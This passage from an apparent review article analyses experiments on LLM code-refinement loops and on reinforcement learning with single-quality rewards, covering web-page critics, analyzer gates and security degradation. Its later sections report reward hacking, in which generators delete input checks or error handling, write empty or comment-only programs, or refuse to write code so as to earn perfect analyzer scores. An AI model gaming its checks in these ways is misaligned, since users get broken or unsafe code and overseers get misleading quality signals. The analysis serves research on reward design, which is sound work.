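The loop achieved this by choosing the round separately for each page. Suppose two pages both start with a code quality of 5. After three rounds one has risen to 6 and the other has fallen to 3, so the average has dropped to 4.5. If the composite scores move the same way, the loop keeps the third revision of the first page and the first draft of the second, and the average of the kept pages is 5.5. Code quality made up a quarter of the composite, so the selection favoured versions with good code even though the visual critic ignored code quality. This benefits anyone who runs such a loop, because they can use an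 earlier version when the last revision is worse.

Some of the gain may be luck, however, because the judge that chose the versions also supplied the reported scores. If four versions were equally good, and the judge's score on each dimension had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.75 points, the error in the composite would have a standard deviation of 0.375. The highest of the four composites would on average be 1.03 standard deviations, or 0.39 points, above the true value. The winner's code-quality score would be too high by the same amount on average, because a version with a large positive error in its composite tends to have positive errors in its individual scores. Sansford and colleagues report a similar gain, 0.38 points, in the weak generator's code quality.

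Despite this match, some of the gain may be real, since revisions of a page do differ in quality and choosing among them should help. But a scoring error of less than one point on a ten-point scale would be enough to produce the whole gain. Only rescoring each chosen page, preferably with a different judge, would distinguish real improvement from luck. The same caution applies to the paper's finding that Sonnet's best version came after the first draft for 86% of requests. If four equally good versions received random scores, one of the three revisions would be chosen as best 75% of the time, and somewhat more often in this loop, which breaks ties in favour of the later version.

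Better evidence that the loop chose pages with good code comes from a version of Distill-Qwen-14B fine-tuned on the loop's selections from the training tasks. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The fine-tuned model wrote each test page in one attempt, so choosing the best of several attempts could not have raised its scores. Its code quality score was 5.099, 3.6% higher than the original model's, and its aesthetics score was 5.7% higher. Visual task accomplishment rose by only 2.9%, compared with 16.8% after three rounds of criticism.

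Sansford and colleagues suggest that the model learned the results of refinement without the clutter that successive revisions leave. Selection could explain the better code equally well, because the training set excluded revisions that had scored badly. Training a second model on every third-round page, good or bad, would distinguish the two explanations. They also report that the fine-tuned model's overall gain was a quarter of the gain from the best versions. If luck inflated the gain from the best versions, training captured more than a quarter of the true improvement.

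### Appearance can get worse too

In that experiment, the visual scores rose in every round for all three generators. However, it ran for only three rounds, and the requests were open-ended, so many different pages would have satisfied them. In *Rubrics as Visual-Repair Context for Self-Evolving UI-to-Code Generation* (August 2026), Xiong, Yang and colleagues tried fifteen rounds on a stricter task, in which the model has to reproduce a given screenshot.

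Screenshot feedback for this task goes back at least to Design2Code, a benchmark of 484 real web pages. Design2Code showed a model the reference page next to its own rendered attempt and asked for a closer match. The basic loop that Xiong and colleagues tested repeats this step. In each round, the model receives the target, a screenshot of its latest attempt and the code, lists the differences itself, and rewrites the whole page. A judge, GPT-5.2, then rates how closely the result matches the target from 0 to 100.

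On UI2Code-Real, a set of 115 pages, GPT-5.4 had gained 2.15 points by round 2, but after round 15 it scored 0.20 points below its first draft. On Design2Code, it gained 0.76 points in the first round but ended 1.82 points below its first draft. All fifteen of GPT-5.2's revisions on Design2Code scored lower than its first draft, the last by 2.73 points.

In these cases, quality fell on the target dimension itself, whereas in the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, the proxy score kept rising while the true score fell. Xiong and colleagues attribute this failure to what they call visual repair coupling, in which an edit to one line of code can change distant parts of the rendered page. Widening a container moves everything inside it, and a new element pushes its neighbours down the page. In one of their examples, the model tried to fix a grey bar that belonged to the wrong part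 of the page, and its revision also changed the scale of the page, the length of the bar and the background colour of another box.

A ten-round comparison on Design2Code included four more models:

| Generator | First draft | Round 10 | Best revision (round) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9 | 85.8 | 87.7 (1) |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4 | 83.9 | 84.6 (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 83.5 (3) |
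| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 80.6 | 81.6 | 81.8 (8) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6 | 81.3 | 81.4 (7) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.3 | 73.6 | 74.3 (7) |

The generators with the best first drafts got worse with revision, and those with the poorest improved most. Code quality showed the reverse pattern, with the weak generator getting worse. A likely reason is that a nearly faithful page has few errors to fix and many correct regions that a revision could damage. The pattern doesn't always hold, since on UI2Code-Real GPT-5.4 had the best first draft and still scored 0.2 points above it after ten rounds. The best revisions in this table also owe less to luck than those of Sansford and colleagues, because each entry is the average of one round over all the pages.

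Noise in the judge's scores does not explain the falls. When Xiong and colleagues had the judge score the first and tenth versions three more times, GPT-5.4's score on Design2Code fell by 1.28 ± 0.09 points and GPT-5.2's by 2.54 ± 0.22. This check would not detect a consistent bias in the judge. The researchers also checked a different measure, which rates five aspects of the match separately, by looking at 60 pairs of consecutive versions themselves. They agreed with the measure on the direction of the change in 47 pairs.

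Some pages suddenly got much worse, which the averages don't show. Xiong and colleagues call it a collapse when a page's overall score drops by at least 8 points in a single round and the average of its five aspect scores also drops clearly. Across three benchmarks, 17.9% of GPT-5.4's pages collapsed at least once, and fewer than a fifth of those had recovered by the last round.

The loop's instructions also had a side effect that none of these scores could detect. The prompt requires a layout exactly 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, and includes an instruction to "avoid responsive rules that change this aspect ratio". A model that followed it would produce a page similar to the fixed shop page.

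### The form of the feedback

Much of the visual damage was avoidable. Xiong and colleagues also tested a more disciplined loop, in which the model lists several possible repairs, picks one for the current round and keeps a record of earlier picks. With this method, GPT-5.4 scored 87.8 on Design2Code after ten rounds, compared with 85.8 with the basic loop and 86.9 for the first draft. Fewer of its pages collapsed, at 11.2%. The three Qwen models' final scores also mostly improved, but the average share of their pages that collapsed rose from 14.8% to 18.1%.

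Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiveWorkspace*, counted the damage element by element. Their system converts both the target screenshot and the current page into the same kind of description, which records the position, text and colour of each visible element and how the elements are grouped. Software compares the two descriptions and lists the differences, with current and desired values, and the system also points to the code behind each element. GPT-5.2 then made one round of repairs to identical first drafts, with different kinds of feedback:

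| Feedback | Differences repaired | Newly defective elements per page | Change in visual fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 34.0% | 14.6 | +0.4 |
| Descriptions of target and current page | 11.8% | 2.4 | −1.2 |
| The same, with a list of differences | 46.3% | 4.9 | +0.7 |
| The same, with locations in the code | 53.8% | 5.1 | +1.9 |

The full system repaired more than screenshot feedback did and broke about a third as many elements. If every repair carried a fixed risk of breaking something else, the full system would have broken more. The result is what one would expect if the damage occurred because nothing guarded against it. The first two measures use the same descriptions that the system feeds to the model, so they may overstate its performance, but the full system still does better on the third, which comes from Design2Code's own evaluator.

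The two studies got different results with plain screenshots. GPT-5.2's pages on Design2Code improved slightly after one round in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues and lost nearly two points in the one by Xiong and colleagues. The studies used different prompts and measures. Xiao and colleagues averaged five automatic scores, including the match of text, position and colour and a general image similarity. Xiong and colleagues had tried an image-similarity model and rejected it as too blunt. Its score barely changed or moved in the wrong direction in 17 of 40 pairs of revisions with clear changes. A half-point change in fidelity may therefore reflect the choice of measure as much as the quality of the page.

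*UI2Code^N* (2025) reports that fidelity kept improving with additional refinement steps in a model that its developers had optimised for the rendered result. The declines in the later study occurred in general-purpose models guided only by a prompt.

### Code structure and working buttons

Studies of screenshot loops rarely measure the code. Gui and colleagues did so for their agent that turns Figma designs into web pages, in which a critic detects faults and a second component repairs them. They compared the agent with a single prompt to the same model, ERNIE 4.5, and provided the design image and the design file in both cases.

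| Measure | Single prompt | Agent with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Visual similarity (higher is better) | 0.692 | 0.799 |
| Absolute positioning | 2.83% | 13.57% |
| Arbitrary style values | 2.06% | 16.71% |
| Meaningful tags, such as header or article | 32.03% | 28.57% |

The agent's pages match the design more closely, but their code is more rigid and has fewer of the tags that screen readers rely on. The critic may not have caused this apparent trade-off, because the agent starts from code that fixed templates produce from the design file, not from the model's own draft. The plugin that relied so heavily on absolute positioning works in much the same way. Refinement may well have made the agent's code less rigid, particularly as the critic looked for faults in the code as well as in the picture. Measuring the template code just before the first repair would show what effect the critic had.

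Another comparison by Gui and colleagues isolates one cause of rigid code. When ERNIE 4.5 received only the design image, it used almost no absolute positioning and no arbitrary values. When it received only the design file, which lists exact coordinates and colours, visual similarity rose from 0.565 to 0.680, but absolute positioning rose to 5.01% and arbitrary values to 6.09%, evidently because the model was copying numbers from the file. Giving it both the image and the file raised similarity to 0.692 and cut both kinds of rigidity by about half or more, although the pixel error grew slightly. Whether a visual critic encourages literal values could likewise depend on the form of its feedback, such as "move the card 14 pixels left" or "align the cards".

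A loop can also protect the code's structure by settling it before visual feedback begins. *ComUICoder* (2026) groups similar blocks in a screenshot and has the model write one reusable component for each group, plus the code specific to each block. The system then compares the result with the target block by block, starting with the worst errors. A page with twelve product cards would have one card component, so a single spacing correction could apply to all twelve. With feedback on a whole screenshot, the model could instead patch each card separately.

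*Coding with Eyes* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that visual feedback improved both correctness and visual similarity, though it tested 984 desktop applications rather than web pages. One agent runs the program, looks at the screen and clicks through it, a second repairs the code, and a third coordinates them. With Gemini 3 Flash in all three roles, the share of programs that passed every check rose from 21.7% to 28.3%, and visual similarity rose from 0.43 to 0.56. Part of the improvement came from ordinary debugging, since a quarter of the programs had failed to start before any repairs and a text-only version of the system reached 24.8% and 0.52.

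The feedback also targeted correctness, because the first agent looked for broken functions as well as ugly layouts. The checks also covered colours and layout, so a program could pass more of them just by looking right. A narrower measure, the share of scripted clicks that worked, rose from 58.6% to 71.3%. The text-based coding tool Cursor CLI did slightly better on clicks, at 73.6%, but worse on appearance, at 0.50. Liu and colleagues did not measure how easy the repaired programs were to maintain. The repairs raised the average cost per application from about 1.5 cents to 21 cents.

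## Experiments with feedback on speed, security or code style

The critics in the web-page loops worked mainly from a picture, and the code changed as a result. Feedback can also target the code itself. A user might ask for a faster program, or a loot might pass on warnings from a static analyzer, which reports likely faults in code without running it. The untargeted dimensions are then other properties of the same code, starting with whether it still works.

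### Four requests about 17 patches

Besides reviewing the literature, Sun and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind. They took 300 problems from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of problems that users had reported to open-source Python projects, with tests for each one. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-Reasoner and GPT-4o each tried to fix every problem, using the same software to read files and run commands. They solved 36%, 20% and 16% of the problems respectively, with 17 problems solved by all three.

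For these 17, each model then received its own working patch and a request to improve the patch's maintainability, security, runtime or memory use. The maintainability and security prompts listed the faults that the static analyzer CodeQL had found and their locations. The runtime and memory prompts named only the quality to improve. All four prompts included an instruction to put correct behaviour first if a trade-off arose. Sun and colleagues tested each new patch, measured the time and peak memory of the test run, and scanned the whole project again with CodeQL.

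Every patch had worked before the request. Their problem-by-problem results give the number that still worked afterwards, out of 17:

| Request | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| Security | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Runtime | 10 | 15 | 16 |
| Memory use | 8 | 16 | 14 |

When GPT-4o was asked to revise its patches for security, 15 of the 17 that had worked stopped working. CodeQL had found no security faults in 15 of the original patches, so most of the requests concerned code with no flagged fault to fix. The two patches that still worked afterwards also had no findings originally, so the requests did not remove a finding from any patch that kept working.

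Some of the loss comes from how the models had to answer. In the first stage, a model could keep trying until it had spent a dollar on the problem. In the second, it had one attempt and had to write its patch in a strict format that lists the changed lines and the lines around them. Many patches failed because the surrounding lines didn't match the file. A fifth request, to return the same patch unchanged, would have shown how many patches fail because of the format alone. But all four requests used the same format, so it doesn't easily explain why GPT-4o kept at least eight patches under each of the other three and only two under this one.

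The requests also often failed to improve the quality they asked for. Of Claude's 16 surviving patches under the maintainability request, 13 had the same number of CodeQL findings as before, one had fewer and two had more, including one that went from 3 findings to 44. GPT-4o did better, with fewer findings in five of its nine surviving patches and more in none.

GPT-4o's largest improvement is doubtful, however. Its count for a patch to xarray, a data-analysis library, fell from 386 to 181, but so did Claude's for the same problem, under all four requests. A fall that doesn't depend on the request probably has some other cause, such as a change in how the scan ran. In the paper's comparison with human programmers, GPT-4o's 17 original patches triggered 423 maintainability recommendations and the developers' own patches only 30, but xarray alone accounts for about nine-tenths of GPT-4o's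 total.

### Did faster patches need more memory?

Sun and colleagues report that asking GPT-4o to improve runtime made its patches use more memory. In one patch for Django, a framework for building websites, memory use rose from about 21 to 177 megabytes. A statistical test on all the surviving patches gave a probability of 0.001 that such an increase would occur by chance. This trade-off is plausible because a program can often save time by storing results instead of recomputing them.

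The individual measurements point to a different explanation. GPT-4o solved five Django problems under the maintainability, runtime and memory requests alike. Each cell shows the time of the test run in seconds and the peak memory in megabytes:

| Django problem | Original patch | Maintainability request | Runtime request | Memory request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11039 | 38.8 s, 43 MB | 14.0 s, 21 MB | 14.1 s, 223 MB | 14.1 s, 21 MB |
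| 13933 | 5.6 s, 21 MB | 3.7 s, 19 MB | 3.7 s, 177 MB | 3.4 s, 19 MB |
| 14238 | 9.3 s, 45 MB | 6.6 s, 21 MB | 6.3 s, 184 MB | 6.2 s, 21 MB |
| 14382 | 57.0 s, 32 MB | 40.5 s, 24 MB | 39.6 s, 168 MB | 40.0 s, 21 MB |
| 16046 | 7.6 s, 26 MB | 5.9 s, 20 MB | 5.9 s, 179 MB | 5.6 s, 20 MB |

Patches written for the runtime request were no faster than those written for the other requests. All 29 of GPT-4o's surviving patches ran faster than the originals, whatever the request. If the extra memory had increased speed, the patches that used it should have been the fastest.

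The memory figures are also strangely uniform. All ten of GPT-4o's surviving patches under the runtime request used between 168 and 223 megabytes, while the original patches for the same problems used between 21 and 111. The other two models mostly stayed near 20 megabytes on these problems under the same request.

A change in the measuring conditions fits these numbers better than a trade-off does, though this is an inference, not a finding of the paper. The original patches may have run on a busier machine, which would explain why almost everything became faster later. GPT-4o's runtime patches may have run in a batch where the memory measurement included another process. Otherwise, GPT-4o made ten separate patches that each used well over 50 megabytes more memory, with no gain in speed over its other revisions. A significance test can't distinguish between these explanations, because it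 only shows that the two sets of measurements differ. Running the old and new patches alternately on the same machine would distinguish between them.

Sun and colleagues have some direct evidence for a trade-off. They read the code for two problems where patches written under the runtime request ran faster than the developers' patches. The models had written simple, direct changes, while the developers had reused existing functions, which ran more slowly but used less memory. But on one of these problems, 16046, GPT-4o's patch under the memory request ran faster and used far less memory than its runtime patch.

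### Ten rounds of improving secure programs

Harm that is hard to notice after one revision may be obvious after ten. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java programs for security-critical jobs, such as checking login tokens or building database queries. Static analyzers and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities in them. GPT-4o revised each program for ten rounds under each of four kinds of request. Each answer became the input for the next round, and nobody corrected the code in between. Analyzers and manual reviewers found 387 vulnerabilities in the resulting 400 versions.

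| Request | Vulnerabilities | Critical ones | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 124 | 37 | Memory safety (42.7%) |
| New features | 158 | 29 | Concurrency (30.4%) |
| Security | 38 | 7 | Cryptography (21.1%) |
| General improvement | 67 | 14 | Input validation (29.8%) |

The programs had no known vulnerabilities at the start, so the count could at first only go up. Human programmers who edited secure code ten times would probably introduce some faults too. The differences between the requests are therefore more informative than the rise itself. A general request, such as "Please improve this code", gives a rough baseline for the harm that rewriting does without a specific target. Efficiency requests led to nearly twice as many vulnerabilities as general requests, and security requests led to just over half as many.

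Asking GPT-4o for security seems to have protected it only partly. Shukla and colleagues count 27% of the rounds with security requests as net improvements. Most of these were among the first three rounds, when the model added input checks and error handling. In later rounds it replaced standard library functions with its own, used outdated ciphers, or added layers of encryption and validation that didn't fit together.

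Feature requests to GPT-4o produced the most vulnerabilities, but this doesn't necessarily show a trade-off between features and security, because new features need new code, which can contain new faults even if the old code stays as safe as it was. Across the experiment, each 10% increase in complexity was associated with 14.3% more vulnerabilities. Counting faults separately in old and new code would show how much the feature requests damaged the old code.

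One of the efficiency chains shows how the damage built up. The original program allocated memory safely. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o made these changes:

- In round 1 it removed bounds checks, which stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory set aside for it.
- By round 3 it was reusing memory in unsafe ways.
- In round 5 it added fixed buffers that several threads, parts of a program running at the same time, could overwrite for one another.
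- In round 7 it wrote its own memory pool, a reserve from which the program takes blocks as needed. The program could go on using blocks that it had already given back.
- By round 10 it was calculating memory addresses in complicated ways that risked writing past the end of a block.

Removing bounds checks could be a real trade-off, since they take time to run. GPT-4o's faulty memory pool looks more like avoidable damage, because programmers have long written pools that are both fast and safe. Each round began with the previous version, so a check removed in round 1 would stay out unless a later revision restored it.

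Shukla and colleagues don't report how much faster the programs became after ten rounds of efficiency requests, or how many still worked correctly. It is therefore unclear whether the loss of security came with any gain in speed.

The sample is also small, with ten programs, one model from 2024, and a single chain for each combination of program and request. The paper's regression treats the 400 versions as separate observations, though they are far from independent. The paper's best-known figure, a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, can't be relative to the original programs, because they had none.

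### When the analyzer finds nothing wrong

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran a similar experiment on 24 programs in Python and Java. After ten rounds with GPT-4o, the static analyzer Semgrep reported more vulnerabilities than at the start in 43.7% of 96 chains. Feature requests again led to an increase most often, in 52.8% of chains, and security requests least often, in 28.6%. But this time performance requests led to an increase less often (38.2%) than general requests for improvement (44.5%).

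The programming language may explain why performance requests looked so much worse in the earlier study. C programmers have to manage memory themselves, whereas Python and Java do most of this for them. Apart from memory-safety faults, efficiency requests in Shukla and colleagues' study led to about 71 vulnerabilities and general requests to about 54. Most of the overall gap was therefore due to memory-safety faults, which Python and Java largely prevent.

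Chen and colleagues also tested three newer models, counting only critical and high-severity faults. By this measure, security got worse in 10.5% of chains with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. However, a model reviewer, Claude Opus 4.5, found more reliability problems at the end than at the start in 42.5% to 52.5% of the chains. These included unclosed files or connections and unfinished methods.

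One remedy is a gate that rejects any revision in which the analyzer finds a new vulnerability. Chen and colleagues tried several gates with GPT-5-Nano and measured two outcomes. The first was the share of chains in which Semgrep found more serious vulnerabilities at the end. The second, which they call latent security degradation, was the share in which the model reviewer found more security faults, including ones that no Semgrep rule covers.

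| Protection | Worse according to Semgrep | Worse according to the reviewer | Lines added or deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Tests only | 10.4% | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Semgrep only | 0% | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Tests and Semgrep | 0% | 12.5% | 39,590 |
| Full system | 0% | 2.1% | 58,216 |

With the Semgrep gate, hidden degradation rose from 12.5% to 20.8%, while the degradation Semgrep detected was zero. This figure had to be zero because the gate rejected every revision that would have raised it, so it is not evidence about faults that Semgrep can't detect.

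Chen and colleagues describe three such faults, which they confirmed by hand. When asked to simplify the code, the generator deleted a function that checked users' input. Semgrep did not flag this because the database queries still used a safe form. When asked to improve performance, the generator replaced specific error handling with an empty block that discards every error. When asked for an administrator shortcut, it added a route that skipped the permission checks. Each revision weakened a defence without adding any pattern that the analyzer's rules match.

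It is less certain that the gate made things worse. If each method ran on 96 chains, as the percentages suggest, hidden degradation occurred in 12 chains without protection and in 20 with the gate. Even if the chains were independent, a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in eight. The gate left the amount of rewriting almost unchanged, which doesn't match Chen and colleagues' suggestion that the model treats a clean scan as proof of safety and then attempts larger rewrites. The gate that used only tests had even more hidden degradation with far less rewriting. The experiment does show that a good deal of hidden degradation can occur even when the gate has a perfect record with its own analyzer.

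Before each round, their full system also lists the functions and patterns in the code that protect the program and that a revision must keep, such as input validation, permission checks and safe database queries. It then rejects any revision that removes an important one, fails a test, adds an analyzer finding or changes too many lines, and passes the reason to the generator for the next attempt. Hidden degradation fell to 2.1%, but the generator completed only 77% of the requested changes.

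### Revising one draft or choosing among several

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared loops with best-of-n sampling that used the same number of model calls, because a loop of four calls should do better than a single call if only because it uses more compute. The paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026, funded by the author's employer, the software company Cerby.

His analyzer loop gives the generator up to three findings per round from Pylint, Bandit and Safety, with security problems first. It keeps a revision only if the code passes the task's example tests and has fewer findings. His version of best-of-n sampling discards drafts that fail the same tests and picks the remaining draft with the best analyzer score, without giving the generator any findings.

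With four calls per task, the results for the four main models were:

| Model | Method | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Model judge's rating (1–5) | HumanEval+ (% correct) | New contests (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Single attempt | 21.4 | 4.30 | 96.4 | 69.8 |
| | Best of four | 15.3 | 4.73 | 98.1 | 68.0 |
| | Analyzer loop | 7.8 | 4.53 | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Single attempt | 29.2 | 3.55 | 81.3 | 21.9 |
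| | Best of four | 21.8 | 3.92 | 84.9 | 25.3 |
| | Analyzer loop | 11.3 | 3.75 | 84.9 | 22.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Single attempt | 26.5 | 3.74 | 96.1 | 27.7 |
| | Best of four | 19.2 | 4.48 | 94.0 | 29.1 |
| | Analyzer loop | 10.2 | 3.94 | 86.1 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Single attempt | 28.9 | 3.96 | 89.2 | 23.0 |
| | Best of four | 20.7 | 4.27 | 86.4 | 24.1 |
| | Analyzer loop | 10.8 | 3.84 | 84.1 | 22.3 |

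The loop left about half as many maintainability issues as best-of-n sampling. Another analyzer, SonarQube, produced the count, but it includes reports from the three tools that guided the loop, so it isn't a held-out measure. The loop had no such advantage on measures that didn't use those tools. Kadam made 16 of these comparisons, covering complexity, the judge's rating and two security tests on four models. The loop was clearly better than best-of-n sampling in one and clearly worse in five, with no clear difference in the other ten.

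The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, rated the loop's code below code chosen from four drafts (best-of-four sampling) for all four models. A second judge from another company, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so for three of them. Two human raters also scored the loop's code lower, but only by 0.14 points, which is within the margin of error. Compared with code from a single attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 rated the loop's code higher for three models and lower only for Gemma 4 26B.

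The security results are similar. With both Gemma models, the loop clearly increased the share of server programs that worked and withstood the test's attacks, from 33.0% to 38.4% and from 30.2% to 36.3%. Best-of-n sampling raised these shares slightly more, to 40.1% and 37.1%. Neither method targeted speed, but the loop clearly lowered gpt-oss-120b's speed score, from 79.4 to 72.2, on a test that counts the instructions a program executes. The changes in the other three models' scores were within the margin of error.

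The loop's effect on correctness is harder to judge. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks with hidden tests, the loop scored 9.94 points below a single attempt with Gemma 4 31B, and also scored lower with Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 26B. Passing the example tests evidently didn't guarantee that a revision would pass the hidden ones. However, the HumanEval+ tasks have been public for so long that models have probably seen them in training. On programming contests held after 1 July 2026, which none of the models could have seen, the loop made no clear difference to any model's score, and Gemma 4 31B's rose by less than one point.

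Kadam offers two explanations for the difference. A model may have memorised good solutions to the old tasks, so that revising them mostly makes them worse. Or a model that already has 96% of its answers right may simply have many to lose and few to gain, like the generators whose nearly faithful web pages got worse with revision. The contest results don't show which explanation is right, because no model came close to a perfect score. They also don't rule out losses of less than about six points.

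The third test, DeepSWE, consists of longer programming tasks in whole projects. Its creators released it after the main models had finished training, so its results make it harder to dismiss the losses as a quirk of an old benchmark. The loop reduced Claude Opus 5.5's success rate on DeepSWE from 75.2% to 66.2%, a drop larger than the margin of error. Kadam ran the same test on nine further models. Most of the differences are too small to mean much individually, but the loop did worse than a single attempt for 11 of the 13 models, which would be unlikely if it had no effect.

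Asking for quality without giving any findings helped even less. With one call per task, an instruction to write good code added 4.0 to 7.1 maintainability issues per 1,000 lines for all four models and made the code 9% to 14% longer. This matches the unreliable results Sun and colleagues got when they asked for improvements.

### Satisfying the analyzer without improving the code

A code generator that receives an analyzer's findings can reduce their number in three ways. It can fix the fault, rewrite the code into a form that the analyzer's rules don't cover, or delete the code that caused the warning. The user wanted only the first, but all three lower the count. A loop that keeps revisions with fewer findings will accept any of them, so reward hacking can occur without any training.

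Kadam reviewed 628 studies, most of which measured only the quality they targeted. In some of them, fixes passed CodeQL but failed human review, deleted code received a perfect maintainability score, and programs gained speed in timing tests from cached results. One security feedback loop, RefleXGen, cut the share of CodeQwen's programs that passed their tests from 86.7% to 69.8%.

More precise feedback can help. EffiLearner, a loop for making programs faster, runs each program and reports the time and memory used by every line. According to Kadam's review, this reduced the running time of CodeLlama-70B's programs by 9.6%, whereas feedback containing only totals for the whole program increased it by 51.9%. Totals don't identify the slow lines, so a generator may rewrite parts that were already fast. The runtime requests in the patch experiment contained no measurements at all.

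### What a test gate contributes

An analyzer loop can also improve correctness. Kadam describes the loop on which he modelled his own, from the 2025 paper *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* by Scott Blyth and colleagues. In each round, the loop marked a few Bandit and Pylint findings at the relevant lines of GPT-4o's code, starting with the most severe security problems. It scored each revision by its remaining problems, but set the score to minus infinity if any test failed. It kept a revision only if it scored at least as well as the previous version. Over ten rounds, the share of programs that Bandit flagged fell from 45.05% to 13.41%, and the share that passed their tests rose from 36.7% to 46.59%.

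Under this scoring rule, revisions can turn failing programs into passing ones, but not the reverse. A program that fails its tests already has the lowest possible score, so the loop accepts any revision of it. Once a program passes, the loop only accepts revisions that also pass.

In an invented example, 37 of 100 programs pass at the start, and each round of revision would repair 2% of the failing programs and break 5% of the passing ones. Without a gate, about 33 programs would pass after ten rounds. With the gate, about 49 would, because it discards revisions that break passing programs. The generator still has to make the repairs, and it is no better at revising than it was without the gate.

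The rising pass rate doesn't show that feedback about style and security helps a generator write correct code, because ten rounds also give a failing program ten more chances to pass, as ten fresh drafts would. A fair comparison would run the loop against best-of-n sampling with the same number of calls and check the results with tests that the gate hadn't used. The fall in flagged programs needs a similar check, because Bandit both guided the revisions and scored them.

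The gate comparison by Chen and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of adding tests. When they added tests to the Semgrep gate, hidden security degradation fell from 20.8% to 12.5%, but the number of lines added or deleted also fell by almost half, so some of the protection may have come from letting fewer changes through. The gate that used only tests had the worst hidden degradation, at 22.9%, so either tests protect security only in combination with an analyzer or differences of this size are mostly noise.

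How much a gate protects also depends on what its tests cover. Kadam's gate could use only the examples that came with each task, and revisions that passed them still failed hidden tests on HumanEval+. Similarly, a revision that deletes an input check will pass any set of tests that contains only valid input. A test that checks whether the program rejects a malicious value would catch the deletion, even though no analyzer rule describes the fault.

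## Training code models on a reward for one quality

A refinement loop that deletes code to remove an analyzer's warnings damages one program, but a model trained with that analyzer as its reward can learn to delete code in other programs too.

### From a score to a change in the model

Many of the systems below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method in which several outputs for the same request compete with one another. One training step runs as follows:

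1. The generator writes a group of outputs for each request in a batch.
2. An automatic critic, such as an analyzer, a set of tests or a vision-language model, gives each output a number, the reward.
3. The training procedure subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage.
4. The procedure adjusts the generator's parameters so that outputs with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. It also limits how far one step can move the model.

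If four pages score 90, 80, 80 and 70, the mean is 80 and the standard deviation about 7.1, so the advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If all four score 80, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that request.

Training can exploit a gap in the score far more thoroughly than a few rounds of revision can. Suppose that a generator returns an empty file once in a hundred attempts, and that the critic gives empty files full marks. A loop with three revisions would produce an empty file for about 3% of requests, and the user would notice and go back to an earlier version. A training step with 256 requests and eight outputs for each produces 2,048 files, most of which nobody reads. About 20 are empty, and most of those beat their group's average score, so empty files become a little more likely and the next step contains more of them. However, training cannot reinforce a shortcut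 that never turns up in the samples.

### Empty programs with perfect scores

In early experiments for *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a generator only for code in which their detector found no faults. The generator learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments.

Their remedy, a method called REAL, adds a reward for passing tests:

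r = α·(quality) + (1 − α)·(share of tests passed)

Quality is 1 if the detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise, and code that doesn't run gets −1 overall. Yao and colleagues also trained models on each reward alone. The table gives the results for a generator with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Coder, as percentages of test tasks:

| Tasks | Measure | Before training | Tests only | Detector only | Both rewards |
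|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General security | Passes all tests | 29.9 | 78.0 | 34.1 | 75.6 |
| | No faults found | 39.0 | 34.8 | 83.5 | 82.9 |
| Database queries | Passes all tests | 64.7 | 87.1 | 63.5 | 85.9 |
| | No faults found | 88.2 | 5.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Maintainability | Passes all tests | 59.0 | 66.7 | 56.5 | 66.7 |
| | No faults found | 15.8 | 15.0 | 94.4 | 92.3 |

The detector-only reward did not lead this generator to write only trivial code. Correctness fell slightly on two sets of tasks and rose on the third. But in the smallest version, with half a billion parameters, the share of maintainability tasks with working programs fell from 19.7% to 4.4%, while 99.8% of its programs had no detected faults. A likely reason is that a strong generator can tidy a working program, whereas a weak one more often gets the reward by writing a program that does very little.

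Rewarding correctness produced the largest side effect in the table. On the database tasks, the number of programs without detected security faults fell from 75 of 85 to 5. These tasks test for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary data. When the test inputs are harmless, a program that pastes user input straight into a query passes the same tests as one that safely keeps the two separate. The reward therefore didn't discourage unsafe queries, but this doesn't explain why the generator moved towards them. Perhaps they were easier to get right, though the experiment doesn't test this.

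When trained on both rewards, the 7-billion-parameter generator came close to the best single-reward result on every measure, so most of the damage from training on one reward was avoidable. The trade-off was larger for the smallest generator, which passed all the tests on the general security tasks 58.5% of the time with both rewards and 73.2% with the test reward alone.

The quality scores in the table come from the same detectors that supplied the reward. The maintainability detector was MyPy, which checks whether a Python program declares the types of its data and uses them consistently. The jump from 15.8% to 92.3% may therefore come largely from added type declarations. Yao and colleagues scored security on one group of tasks and maintainability on another, so their results can't show whether training for security made code harder to maintain.

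Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) encountered the problem in *PurpCode* when they gave a reward of 1 to answers that passed every check and 0 to all others. On tasks that asked for secure code, the model learned that writing no code always counts as secure. They then gave the full reward only to answers that contained secure code, and 0.8 to refusals without code. They still rewarded refusals because the model has to turn down requests for malicious programs, and because a refusal is better than vulnerable code.

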